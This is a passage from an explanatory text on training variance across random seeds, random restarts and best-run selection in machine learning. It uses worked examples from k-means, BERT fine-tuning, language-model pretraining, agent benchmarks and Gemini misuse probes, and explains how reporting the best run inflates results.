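Jordan found several cases, including short training, in which some runs were truly better than others. After only four passes through CIFAR-10, scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and he estimated that it would still be 0.52 points with unlimited test images.

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT (trained the existing models further) to recognize paraphrases, 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but he estimated that its true performance, without the noise from using a finite test set, had a standard deviation of only 0.21. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08. Choosing a good run can therefore help a lot with the larger model, though it is nearly pointless with the smaller one.

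Runs that score about the same on a benchmark may differ more on unfamiliar data, and this case matters most for models in use. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and tested them on five sets of photographs. On the two sets most like the training data, the estimated standard deviation was at most 0.07 points. On the three less similar sets, the variance was at least six times as large.

Yuan and Zobel (2025) found much larger spreads in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*. They trained nine kinds of text classifier, each from 100 seeds, on up to three tasks: judging sentiment, detecting fake news and answering yes-or-no questions. Scores were stable for older statistical methods but not for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Across seeds, the transformers' F1 score, which combines two kinds of error on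 a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation above 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases, compared with only about 0.015 or less from resampling the test set.

Those transformers may have been poorly tuned, though. All of the basic ones used the same learning rate, and on fake news one model had an average recall of exactly 0.50 in every resampled test set, which is what a two-class model gets by giving every text the same label. Failed runs like this would greatly widen the spread. The experiment therefore shows how unreliable an untuned transformer can be, but its figures are not good evidence of how much carefully tuned ones vary.

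Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, noticed the problem early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one method ten times to make a simulated robot run, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different methods, and the difference between them was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). At the time, some papers averaged fewer than five runs, and others reported only the best few.

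The example shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will show a much larger difference between the groups than others. The test also used data from the whole course of training, where neighboring points are closely related, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence.

### A fine-tuned model that lost eight points

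In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training data and recipes by their scores on 1,000 questions. Then they trained one recipe with three seeds, changing nothing else, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They write that the check overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

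The paper gives the sampling error of a test this size as ±3.4 points and describes the training variance as roughly twice as large. That ratio seems to compare the full range of scores, 7.7 points, with the 3.4-point margin. If this is the usual 95% margin, the corresponding standard deviation is 3.4 / 1.96, or about 1.7 points. The standard deviation across the three seeds was 4.4 points, about two and a half times as large.

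Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation. Even the lower end is above 1.7, but the calculation assumes a bell curve, and these scores look more like two normal runs and one failure. In the low run, 41% of answers lacked the final line needed for scoring, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so some of the lost accuracy may come from not following the answer format. Two of the three runs scored within 0.2 points of each other, so a researcher who ran only those two would have thought the method very stable.

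The gap between the two kinds of error is smaller in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), which fine-tuned models to write Nepali in the Latin alphabet. Scores on a measure of overlap with reference texts had standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points across seeds. The 95% intervals from resampling the test set were 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 0.5 points. Seeds therefore caused somewhat more variation than the choice of test examples, although the paper describes the two as the same size.

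### Language models trained from scratch

Training a large language model from scratch is so expensive that few teams do it more than once. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five small model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds at each size, even though the runs often gave different answers to individual questions.

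Two of the 50 runs were clear exceptions, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had sudden jumps in training error, and both were among the ten runs of the largest model. It is unclear whether such failures become more common as models grow. Their internal statistics began to look unusual long before their scores fell, but predicting the final result reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

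Experiments with larger models have used fewer seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model benefits from training on artificial data before real text. Three 3-billion-parameter models trained only on real text, each with a different seed, averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% across a set of tasks. Training on artificial data first raised these averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so one seed would have been enough to show the gain. On a test of grammar, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so one seed could have made the artificial data look either harmful or helpful.

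In *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web pages for use as training text, the difference between methods was also larger than the variation between seeds. Models with 400 million parameters, trained from five seeds on each version of the text, averaged 0.154 and 0.142 on a combined score, with standard deviations of about 0.004. Every run on the better text scored higher than every run on the other.

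These results come from averages over many tasks, which vary less between seeds than scores on single benchmarks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between eight seeds on many individual benchmarks, for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The differences remained when every run used the same data order and only the initial weights changed. A few measures, including HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, were relatively stable.

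Teams that can do only one training run can still use it to rank benchmarks by noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures how much scores fluctuate between the last few saved copies of a model from a single run. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations also varied more between models with different initial weights (R² = 0.82) or different data orders (R² = 0.86). A single run can't show how often runs fail altogether, as two did in *PolyPythias*.

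### Asking a finished model again

Many recent papers on language models report "seeds" that vary how answers are sampled from one trained model, not how the model is trained.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that reason at length before answering, running each model 20 times on three sets of mathematics problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. Scores varied most on two competitions with only 30 and 40 problems.

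The upper figure, 15 points, is too high to be a standard deviation if a model answers each problem independently, because the binomial formula gives at most 9.1 points for 30 problems. It is more likely the gap between high and low runs. Even so, a model can gain or lose several points without any change to its weights.

Several research groups reported that reinforcement learning had raised a small reasoning model's scores on the 30-problem competition. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that all these gains fell within the range of scores the original model produced by chance. A gain inside that range could still be real, since averages over many runs can separate models whose single runs overlap. But when the team repeatedly tested models trained with reinforcement learning under the same conditions, they found few or no statistically significant gains.

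Averaging several answers to each question reduces the differences between seeds. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives scores for the same 30-problem competition, averaged over eight answers per problem. One small model scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% with three evaluation seeds. Its averages over four competitions varied less, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%.

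Agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, also give different results from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to fix. They ran each model in two scaffolds (the programs that let a model read files and run commands) and at two temperatures, ten times per combination, making 60,000 attempts in total. The best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the worst, depending on the combination.

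They measured only inference, meaning the use of already trained models, so their results don't show how much an agent would change if its model were retrained.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs they compared. One reason is the changing batch sizes described earlier. One model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0. For another, lowering the temperature reduced the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0 points.

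Much of the variation comes from problems that an agent solves only some of the time. One agent solved 34.4% of problems in an average run. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% all five times.

Reruns don't capture the uncertainty from having only 500 problems. For the agent that averaged 31.4%, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points for a single score, about twice the 1.0 points seen between runs. The smaller figure is enough for a developer who cares only about these 500 problems, but one who wants to know how well the agent fixes software in general needs the larger one.

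When two models answer the same questions, some of the uncertainty from question difficulty cancels out. Wang found that most of the remaining uncertainty usually comes from sampling answers, so sampling more answers per question can make a comparison much more precise.

### The measurements by setting

Spreads in the table are in percentage points unless otherwise noted. "Range" is the best score minus the worst, and it tends to grow with the number of runs.

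| Setting | What varied | Number of runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks (Bouthillier and colleagues) | One source of randomness at a time | 200 per source | Variance from initial weights generally under half that from data resampling |
| Gamma-ray data, neural network (Raste and colleagues) | Training seed, then data split | 50 each | Range 0.006, then 0.015, on a 0–1 scale |
| CIFAR-10, short training (Picard) | Training seed | 10,000 | SD 0.23, range 1.82 |
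| ImageNet, pretrained networks (Picard) | Training seed, mostly shared starting weights | 50 per network | SD about 0.1, range 0.37–0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, long training (Jordan) | Training seed | 60,000 | SD 0.15 on the test set, estimated 0.03 on unlimited images |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned (Jordan) | Training seed | 1,000 | SD 2.24 on the test set, estimated 2.08 on unlimited examples |
| Text classification with transformers (Yuan and Zobel) | Training seed | 100 per model and task | SD above 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases, on a 0–1 scale |
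| Simulated running robot (Henderson and colleagues) | Training seed | 10 | Two groups of five differed significantly |
| Language models up to 410 million parameters (van der Wal and colleagues) | Initial weights and data order | 10 per size | Mostly stable, 2 outliers in 50 runs |
| Language model with 3 billion parameters (*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*) | Initial weights and data order | 3 | Range 0.5 on the task average, 1.6 on grammar |
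| Greek reasoning, fine-tuned (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | Training seed | 3 | SD 4.4, range 7.7 |
| Mathematics problems, finished models (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Sampled answers | 20 per model | Reported as 5–15 |
| Software problems, finished agents (Bjarnason and colleagues) | Repeated attempts | 10 per combination | Range 2.2–6.0 |

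## Random restarts and poor local minima

When a run goes badly, a researcher can try a random restart, which means training again from a new random starting point and keeping the better result. Researchers used restarts long before deep learning. A simple case where they help is k-means clustering, which sorts unlabeled data into k groups.

k-means starts with k random data points as cluster centers. It assigns every point to its nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The objective is the sum of squared distances between the points and their centers. Neither step can increase this sum, so the algorithm only goes downhill. It can therefore end in a local minimum, which is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one may exist elsewhere.

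### Four points and a bad start

Suppose the data are the four corners of a rectangle 6 units wide and 2 high, and we want two clusters. The best solution puts the two left corners in one cluster and the two right corners in the other. Each center is then 1 unit from its points, and the objective is 4 × 1² = 4.

Now suppose the algorithm starts from the two left corners. The bottom right corner is closer to the bottom left (squared distance 36) than to the top left (40), so it joins the bottom left, and the top right joins the top left. The centers move to the middle of the bottom and top edges, 3 units from their points. The objective is now 4 × 3² = 36, nine times the best value. But every point is still closer to its own center (squared distance 9) than to the other (13), so the algorithm stops.

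Two of the six possible pairs of starting corners lead to this result, so one run in three fails. A popular variant, k-means++, spreads out the starting centers by drawing the first at random and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest center already chosen. From any corner, the squared distances to the others are 4, 36 and 40, so k-means++ makes the bad choice with probability 4/80, which lowers the failure rate from one in three to 5%.

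### The restart procedure

1. Draw a new random starting point.
2. Run the algorithm until it stops.
3. Record how well the run did by a criterion fixed in advance.
4. After n runs, keep the best one and discard the others.

Researchers choose among k-means runs by comparing the training objective, so they need no labels or validation data to make the choice. A neural network can reach a low training error by memorizing its examples, so researchers usually choose among networks by validation score instead.

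Restarts and seed repeats can involve the same computation, but researchers use the results differently. A researcher who restarts a method five times keeps the best of the five runs, while one who repeats it with five seeds uses all five scores to measure their mean and spread. If a method includes ten restarts, one result takes ten runs, and five seed repeats take fifty runs.

### The chance of success and the expected best score

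Suppose each run independently succeeds with probability p. All n runs fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

In the rectangle example, p is 2/3 for ordinary k-means, so the probability that three runs all fail is 1/27. The formula also gives the number of runs, n, needed for a chosen chance of at least one success. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1−p).

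When few runs succeed, finding a good model takes many runs. *Find Central Dogma Again* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on pairs of English sentences and tested whether it could then match DNA with proteins. Getting one good model took more than 100 runs. If each run has a 1% chance of success, 100 runs have only a 63% chance of producing at least one good model, and a 95% chance takes 299 runs. The training loss on English sentences doesn't reveal which run will work on genes. Selecting one requires scoring the runs on labeled gene data, so the chosen model's success no longer depends on English data alone.

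Most scores are not simply successes or failures. Let F(x) be the probability that one run scores at most x. The best of n runs scores at most x only if all of them do, which for independent runs has probability F(x)ⁿ. The derivative of F(x)ⁿ is nf(x)F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where f is the density of a single score, so the expected best score is

∫ x · nf(x)F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Bajgar and colleagues give the expected maximum of five draws from a standard normal distribution as 1.16, and of ten draws as 1.54. If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of five runs is μ + 1.16σ. Doubling the runs to ten adds only another 0.38σ.

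A wide spread therefore raises the expected best score. If the scores in the earlier table of five invented runs are normally distributed, the expected best of five is 86.3 for the method with the higher mean and 87.2 for the one with the wider spread.

### A ranking that reverses at six runs

Take two new invented methods. Method A scores 90 in 30% of runs and 50 in the rest. Method B scores 85 in 60% of runs and 50 in the rest. If we can identify the best run without error, the expected best scores are

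A: 50 + 40 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

B: 50 + 35 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ)

| Runs | A succeeds at least once | A's expected best | B succeeds at least once | B's expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 62.0 | 60% | 71.0 |
| 2 | 51% | 70.4 | 84% | 79.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 83.3 | 99.0% | 84.6 |
| 6 | 88% | 85.3 | 99.6% | 84.9 |
| 10 | 97% | 88.9 | 99.99% | 85.0 |

B leads by nine points when each method gets a single run and still leads when each gets five, but A leads from six runs onward. Extra runs mainly reduce the risk of ending up with a failed run. A benefits more from them because it fails more often than B, and it can score above 85, which B never can.

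The ranking can reverse even earlier if we compare the methods by their probability of winning. With two or more runs each, A is more likely to win, because one successful run of A beats any result from B. With exactly two runs each, A wins 51% of the time, B wins 41%, and they tie otherwise. B still has the higher expected score at that point because its results are less often disastrous.

### How many restarts are enough?

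De Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, says that clustering studies often use 10, 20, 50 or 100 restarts on every dataset without giving a reason. Before any of r runs begins, each is equally likely to turn out the best, so the chance that the last one beats all the others is at most 1/r. Adding up these chances for runs 2 to 100 shows that, after the first run, the best result so far will improve at most about four times on average.

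De Amorim uses this limit and estimates based on how often the same results recur to decide when to stop. In tests on 34 datasets with a tolerance of 5%, the rule used between 6 and 40 restarts, with a median of 32. The median gap to the best objective seen was about 0.002%. On 14 datasets the rule reached 40 restarts, the maximum at that tolerance, so a fixed count of ten would probably have been too low for many of them.

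A good objective value does not guarantee correct clusters. De Amorim cites a benchmark study by Fränti and Sieranoja in which repeating k-means 100 times reduced the share of wrong clusters from about 15% to 6%. Adding a better way of choosing the starting centers reduced it to 1%. Restarts helped least when the clusters were far apart, probably because a center that starts in the wrong place has no nearby points to pull it across the gap.

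### Do large networks get stuck?

Training a neural network is also a downhill search, so it could in principle end in a poor local minimum. One reason to expect this to be rare is that a network has millions of weights, and a point is a local minimum only if the error does not fall in any direction. But runs can still fail, because training can also stall where the error surface is nearly flat.

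Jordan's 60,000 fully trained image classifiers are strong evidence that poor local minima are not always a practical problem. The best run beat the worst by only 1.4 points, so no run ended in a very poor minimum, and restarts would have helped very little.

Language models trained from scratch are less reliable. Van der Wal and colleagues found two clear outliers in 50 runs. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 124 million weights, changing only the initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 19.0 to 19.7, but the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Oskin describes the training recipe as ordinary and gives no cause for the failures. Eight runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and neither experiment shows whether the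 bad runs were in true local minima.

Oskin's models also show why the criterion for keeping a run matters. Oskin studied how easily people can interpret a model's internal parts, and the three failed models scored higher on one measure of this than all five good ones. Keeping the run that scored highest on that measure would have selected a failed model. Oskin avoided this by separating good runs from bad ones by prediction quality before computing any interpretability scores.

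### Fine-tuning runs that fail outright

The best-documented failures come from fine-tuning BERT on small datasets, a common practice around 2020. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned its larger version 2,100 times across four tasks. They varied only the data order and the starting weights of the last layer, which has 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. On the three smaller tasks, some runs did about as well as always giving the most common answer. On two of these, the scores formed two peaks, one for failed runs and one for successful ones.

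Keeping the best run made BERT look much stronger. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best of 625 runs scored 77.3%, compared with 70.4% in earlier published work using the same model. On a paraphrase task, the best BERT run beat the published scores of several newer models. Part of these gains is luck, because the same few hundred examples were used both to choose the best run and to score it.

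Failed runs could often be identified early in training, which reduces the computation that restarts need. With enough computation for 20 full runs on the paraphrase task, the best plan was to start 41 runs, stop them all after 30% of training and finish only the 11 most promising, which uses the equivalent of 41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20 full runs. The improvement over training 20 models to completion was small but fairly consistent across tasks.

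Dodge and colleagues also found that one set of starting weights ranked among the top three on all four tasks. By chance alone, such a set would appear in only about one such experiment in 200. This suggests that some starting weights are better for this model, although the researchers noticed the pattern only after looking at the results.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* that runs on small datasets fail mainly because they train for too few steps. They count a run as failed if it ends no more accurate than always choosing the most common label. BERT's developers had dealt with unstable runs by restarting and keeping the best, and many researchers had blamed the size of the datasets. When Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each, many more runs failed, but the failures almost disappeared when they trained on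 the small datasets for as many steps as on the full ones.

The failed runs had not learned their training examples. Their training loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both answers a probability of 50%. The gradients, which the algorithm uses to update the weights, had almost vanished in the lower layers. A map of the loss around one failed and one successful model showed the failed one in a valley where the loss was high, with a barrier between it and the good solution. This looks like a local minimum, but the map covers only two of the millions of directions in which the weights can change, and the loss may fall along another.

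Part of the cause was a missing correction in the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. The correction makes the first steps smaller, and at standard settings it reduces the tenth step to about 15% of its uncorrected size. Mosbach and colleagues restored it and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of three. On the sentence task, the mean of 25 runs rose from 50.9% to 67.3%. A typical 20-pass run was therefore about as good as the best of the 25 old runs (67.5%), which together took 75 passes.

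Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, used the new recipe with RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, but some of their ten seeds still failed. Across six tasks, accuracy averaged 78.7%, and the standard deviation between seeds averaged 11.1 points. For the newer Llama-3.2-1B, the average standard deviation was only 2.4 points.

Bui and Wang argue that in failed runs the gradients from correctly and wrongly classified examples cancel out. Their remedy gives the correctly classified examples little weight at first and gradually increases it. With RoBERTa-large, this raised average accuracy to 85.8% and cut the average standard deviation to 1.4 points. The remedy clearly helps, but the explanation is less certain, because gradients from different examples cancel wherever training converges, including at good solutions, and the detailed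 measurements compare just one failed run with one successful run.

Training can also collapse in reinforcement learning. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on household tasks in a text-based game, with an extra training signal for predicting what it would observe next. Two of three seeds collapsed and did not recover, while the third gave the best result of any run with that signal. Reporting only the best of the three would hide the collapses and make the method look excellent.

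### Probes that keep the lowest loss

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Training one takes very little compute, even with several restarts. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a way to train a probe to tell true statements from false ones without labels. The usual procedure trains probes from several random starting points and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

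*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the idea. Each question gives a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and its loss for the pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when the probe assigns at least one of the statements a probability near 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

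A probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that for any rule that sorts questions into two groups, there is a probe that follows the rule and has zero loss. For example, if a probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of words, and does the reverse for the others, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. A probe that labels every true statement false and every false statement true also has zero loss.

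The proof allows the probe to be any function, but real probes are usually linear and can only use information that is easy to read from the activations. This limits the rules a probe can learn, but it doesn't ensure that the probe tracks truth. More restarts can find a probe with a lower loss, but that probe may still be wrong because the loss also rewards the wrong answer.

With labeled data, restarts are safer but may improve results only slightly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each type of probe for Google's Gemini models from 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this reduced the test loss by 0.008 on average, with a median reduction of 0.003. Switching from a simple linear probe to the best design reduced the test loss by 0.039.

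### When to restart a solver

Some randomized programs search for a solution that is easy to check, such as true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The program can stop once it finds a solution, so restarts only save time. Suppose a solver finishes in 1 second in half of its runs and in 1,000 seconds in the other half. Without restarts, it takes 500.5 seconds on average. Restarting it every second until it finishes reduces the average to 2 seconds.

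In general, if a run finishes within the cutoff t with probability q, the expected time is

t(1−q)/q + the average time of runs that finish within t

Lorenz and Nickerl (2019), in *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, explain that restarting at the best fixed cutoff beats every other schedule, but finding that cutoff requires detailed knowledge of how long the solver takes on a given problem. Luby's universal strategy requires no such knowledge and varies the cutoff in the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in multiples of a basic unit. On 1,632 formulas, Lorenz and Nickerl estimated that ideal fixed cutoffs would make the solver ProbSAT 1.39 times as fast on average. Cutoffs predicted by machine learning achieved a speedup of only 1.06, or about 1.21 on hard formulas.

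More elaborate schedules, which divide computation among several runs in progress, suit long runs better than short ones. *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms* (2014) notes that k-means usually finishes in so few steps that such schedules bring little benefit.

### Part of the method or a hidden advantage

Restarts count as part of a method if its users will also restart it, with the same number of runs and the same criterion for choosing the best one. k-means easily meets this condition, because popular software restarts it by default and every user can compute the objective. The translation teams mentioned earlier can also restart, provided they have data for choosing the best run. But for the email filter that retrains for each user, a score that depends on 25 restarts is weak evidence of how well it will work.

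Restarts give a method a hidden advantage when it gets more of them than its competitor and readers do not know it. In the invented example, B beats A when both have one run or both have five, but A wins by 88.9 to 84.6 when it gets ten runs and B gets five. A new method can also gain an advantage when the older one gets too few restarts. As de Amorim points out, k-means++ with too few restarts is a weak baseline on a difficult dataset, so a new clustering algorithm can beat it without being better. Matching the number of runs removes this advantage, though the methods may still differ in computation per run.

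Dropping failed runs from an average has a similar effect. Oskin excluded three of eight models but published the results of all eight, so readers can see how often training failed. Without that information, an average of successful runs can be badly misleading. Method A would appear to beat B by 90 to 85, although B has the higher average over all runs, at 71 to A's 62. A would also need 3.3 runs on average to produce one success, compared with 1.7 for B.

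## Choosing which run to report

A researcher who has trained a method ten times can publish the average score or the score of one run. Picking one run is reasonable if users will also train several models and keep the best, but the meaning of the published score depends on the data used to pick the run. A careful researcher picks the run with the best validation score and only then scores it on the test set, rather than publishing the same score that was used to pick it.

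### How much selection can gain

Bajgar and colleagues work out the expected test score of the run that does best on validation out of n runs. They assume that validation and test scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ across runs.

A run that lies z standard deviations above the mean on the validation set lies, on average, ρz standard deviations above the mean on the test set. The best of n validation scores lies above the mean by the expected maximum of n standard normals, which is 1.54 for ten runs. The expected test score of the selected run is therefore

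μ + ρσ × E[max of n standard normals]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores. If σ is 1 point and n is 10, selection gains 0.23 points at a correlation of 0.15 and 1.28 points at 0.83. At a correlation of zero it gains nothing, and the researcher might as well have picked a run at random.

To measure the correlation in practice, Bajgar and colleagues trained an image classifier 74 times on CIFAR-100 and a reading-comprehension model 370 times, keeping the hyperparameters fixed. The correlations between validation and test accuracy were 0.10 and 0.18. They then trained the reading model 197 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters, and the correlation rose to 0.83. (These are rank correlations, which nearly equal ρ when scores are normal.) A bad learning rate hurts a model on any data, so it lowers both scores, whereas most of the difference between two seeds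 was luck on one particular set of examples.

Their results also allow a check of the formula. With random hyperparameters, the middle half of the reading model's scores spanned 2.9 points, which corresponds to a σ of about 2.1 for a normal distribution. The formula then gives a gain of 2.1 points for the best of five runs and 3.3 points for the best of twenty. The actual averages were 61.3% for one run, 63.3% for the best of five and 63.5% for the best of twenty, gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points. The formula is therefore close for five runs but overestimates the gain for twenty. Random settings produced some very poor runs but no correspondingly good ones, so the best runs all scored close to a ceiling.

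### What determines the correlation

We can treat each run's score as its true quality plus noise from the finite set of examples. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality between runs, meaning the spread we would see with unlimited test data. The noise on the validation set is independent of the noise on the test set, because the examples are different. The only thing the two scores share is true quality, so their covariance is τ². If the two sets are equally large, both scores have standard deviation σ, and

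ρ = τ² / σ²

Jordan's measurements, described earlier, include estimates of both σ and τ. The next table shows the gain, in percentage points, that these estimates imply for choosing the best of ten runs, assuming normally distributed scores and a validation set as large as the test set.

| Model | σ | τ | ρ | Gain on untouched test data | Apparent gain if the test set picks the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
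| CIFAR-10 classifier, long training | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Smaller BERT, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.23 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 | 2.97 | 3.45 |

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, selection uses ten times the computation to gain a hundredth of a point. Even an unlimited validation set, which would identify the best run without error, would raise the gain to only 1.54 × 0.033 = 0.05 points, because the runs are almost equally good. For the larger BERT, selection is well worth the extra computation, although the exact gain is uncertain because a few failed runs can make the distribution far from normal.

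### Reporting an expected best instead of one winner

The test score of a single selected run is noisy, since another set of ten runs would have had a different winner. Bajgar and colleagues recommend training more runs than n and estimating the average score that the best of n would get. They sort all m runs from worst to best validation score and give the run in position j the weight

(j/m)ⁿ − ((j−1)/m)ⁿ

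The estimate is a weighted average of the m runs' test scores. The weight on run j is the probability that it has the best validation score among n runs drawn at random, with replacement, from the m.

Suppose the five invented runs of method A from the first table, sorted from lowest to highest validation score, have test scores of 84.7, 85.1, 86.0, 85.3 and 86.4. For n = 2 the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the weighted average is 85.8. The plain mean is 85.5, and a paper that reported only the run with the best validation score would give 86.4.

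The method does not specify n. Bajgar and colleagues chose five for the reading model because it takes about two hours to train on one GPU, so anyone could repeat the procedure overnight. They admit that choosing n freely gives researchers another chance to cherry-pick, but expect the first paper on each benchmark to set a convention that later ones follow. A researcher who publishes the validation and test scores of every run avoids the problem, because readers can calculate the result for any n up to about the number of runs.

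Such reporting was rare when Bajgar and colleagues wrote. None of more than ten papers on the children's-book test they used for the reading model gave a significance test or a confidence interval. With hyperparameters fixed, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.98 points for the image classifier and 1.20 for the reading model. Both spreads were larger than the median gap between successive published results on the same dataset, which was 0.86 and 1.15 points respectively. They also object that a "best single model" claim is almost impossible to refute, because it asserts that some run once reached a certain score, and no number of worse runs can disprove that.

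### A hundred seeds per probe

Google DeepMind used validation-based selection on a large scale in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which compares probes that detect misuse of a language model. Keeping the best of 100 seeds cut the test loss by only 0.008 on average, far less than a better design did. The researchers therefore recommend looking for a better design before searching through seeds.

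One reason for the small gain may be that the validation data differed from the test data. The researchers did this on purpose to avoid setting the probes' decision thresholds on the kind of data used for the final score. The validation set held only short prompts, while the test set also included very long prompts, conversations with several turns and attempts to disguise a harmful request. A seed that does well on short prompts may do badly on long ones, which lowers ρ and so reduces the benefit of selection. If seeds that scored higher on the validation data tended to score lower on the test data, ρ would be negative and selection would do harm.

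The paper notes that the best seed on the test set was often much better than the selected one, and suggests that a better mix of validation data might narrow the gap. Some of the gap would remain with any mix, because validation data can't be used to predict which seed will be lucky on the test set. Even if all 100 seeds were equally good, the luckiest would beat the average by about 2.5 standard deviations of the test noise.

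To compare two designs, the researchers asked how often one would beat the other if each received 100 seeds and kept its validation winner. Training 100 seeds of each gives only one such contest, so they simulated many more by bootstrapping:

1. Draw seeds at random, with replacement, from those already trained for each design.
2. In each draw, keep the seed with the lowest validation loss.
3. Compare the test losses of the two winners.
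4. Repeat many times and count how often each design wins.

The chosen probe beat the linear baselines in every simulated contest and a stronger baseline in more than 99.6% of them. It won 51% of contests against one of the two other leading designs and 48% against the other, so these results give no reason to prefer any of the three.

This is the right comparison for a team that will train 100 seeds and keep one. But the result for each design rests almost entirely on three runs, however many contests are simulated. If each draw takes 100 seeds with replacement from the same 100, then by the weights given above the best validation seed is selected in 63% of draws, the second best in 23% and the third best in 9%. Bajgar and colleagues had the same problem when they resampled best runs, and addressed it by smoothing the pool of scores before drawing from it. Resampling seeds also leaves out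 test-sampling noise, because every contest uses the same test examples.

### When one score both selects and reports

If the test set picks the run, the selecting score and the reported score are identical, so the correlation between them is 1. The expected published score is μ + σ × E[max], while a fresh test set of the same size would give μ + ρσ × E[max]. The published score is too high by

(1 − ρ) × σ × E[max of n standard normals]

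With a σ of 1 point and ten runs, the inflation is 1.31 points when ρ is 0.15 and 0.26 points when ρ is 0.83. Selecting on the test set therefore inflates the reported gain most when the real gain from selection is smallest. In the table based on Jordan's figures, a researcher who selected on the test set would report a gain of 1.23 points for the smaller BERT, when the real gain is 0.08.

The same thing happens when a researcher picks a run by its validation score and then publishes that score, as with the best of the 625 BERT runs described earlier.

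The inflation occurs even when scores are not normally distributed. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that when several models share a validation set, the winner's score overstates its true performance on average. For equally good models, the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so a validation set four times as large about halves it. Real differences between the models can only reduce the average excess over the best model's true score, because chance then has less influence on which one wins.

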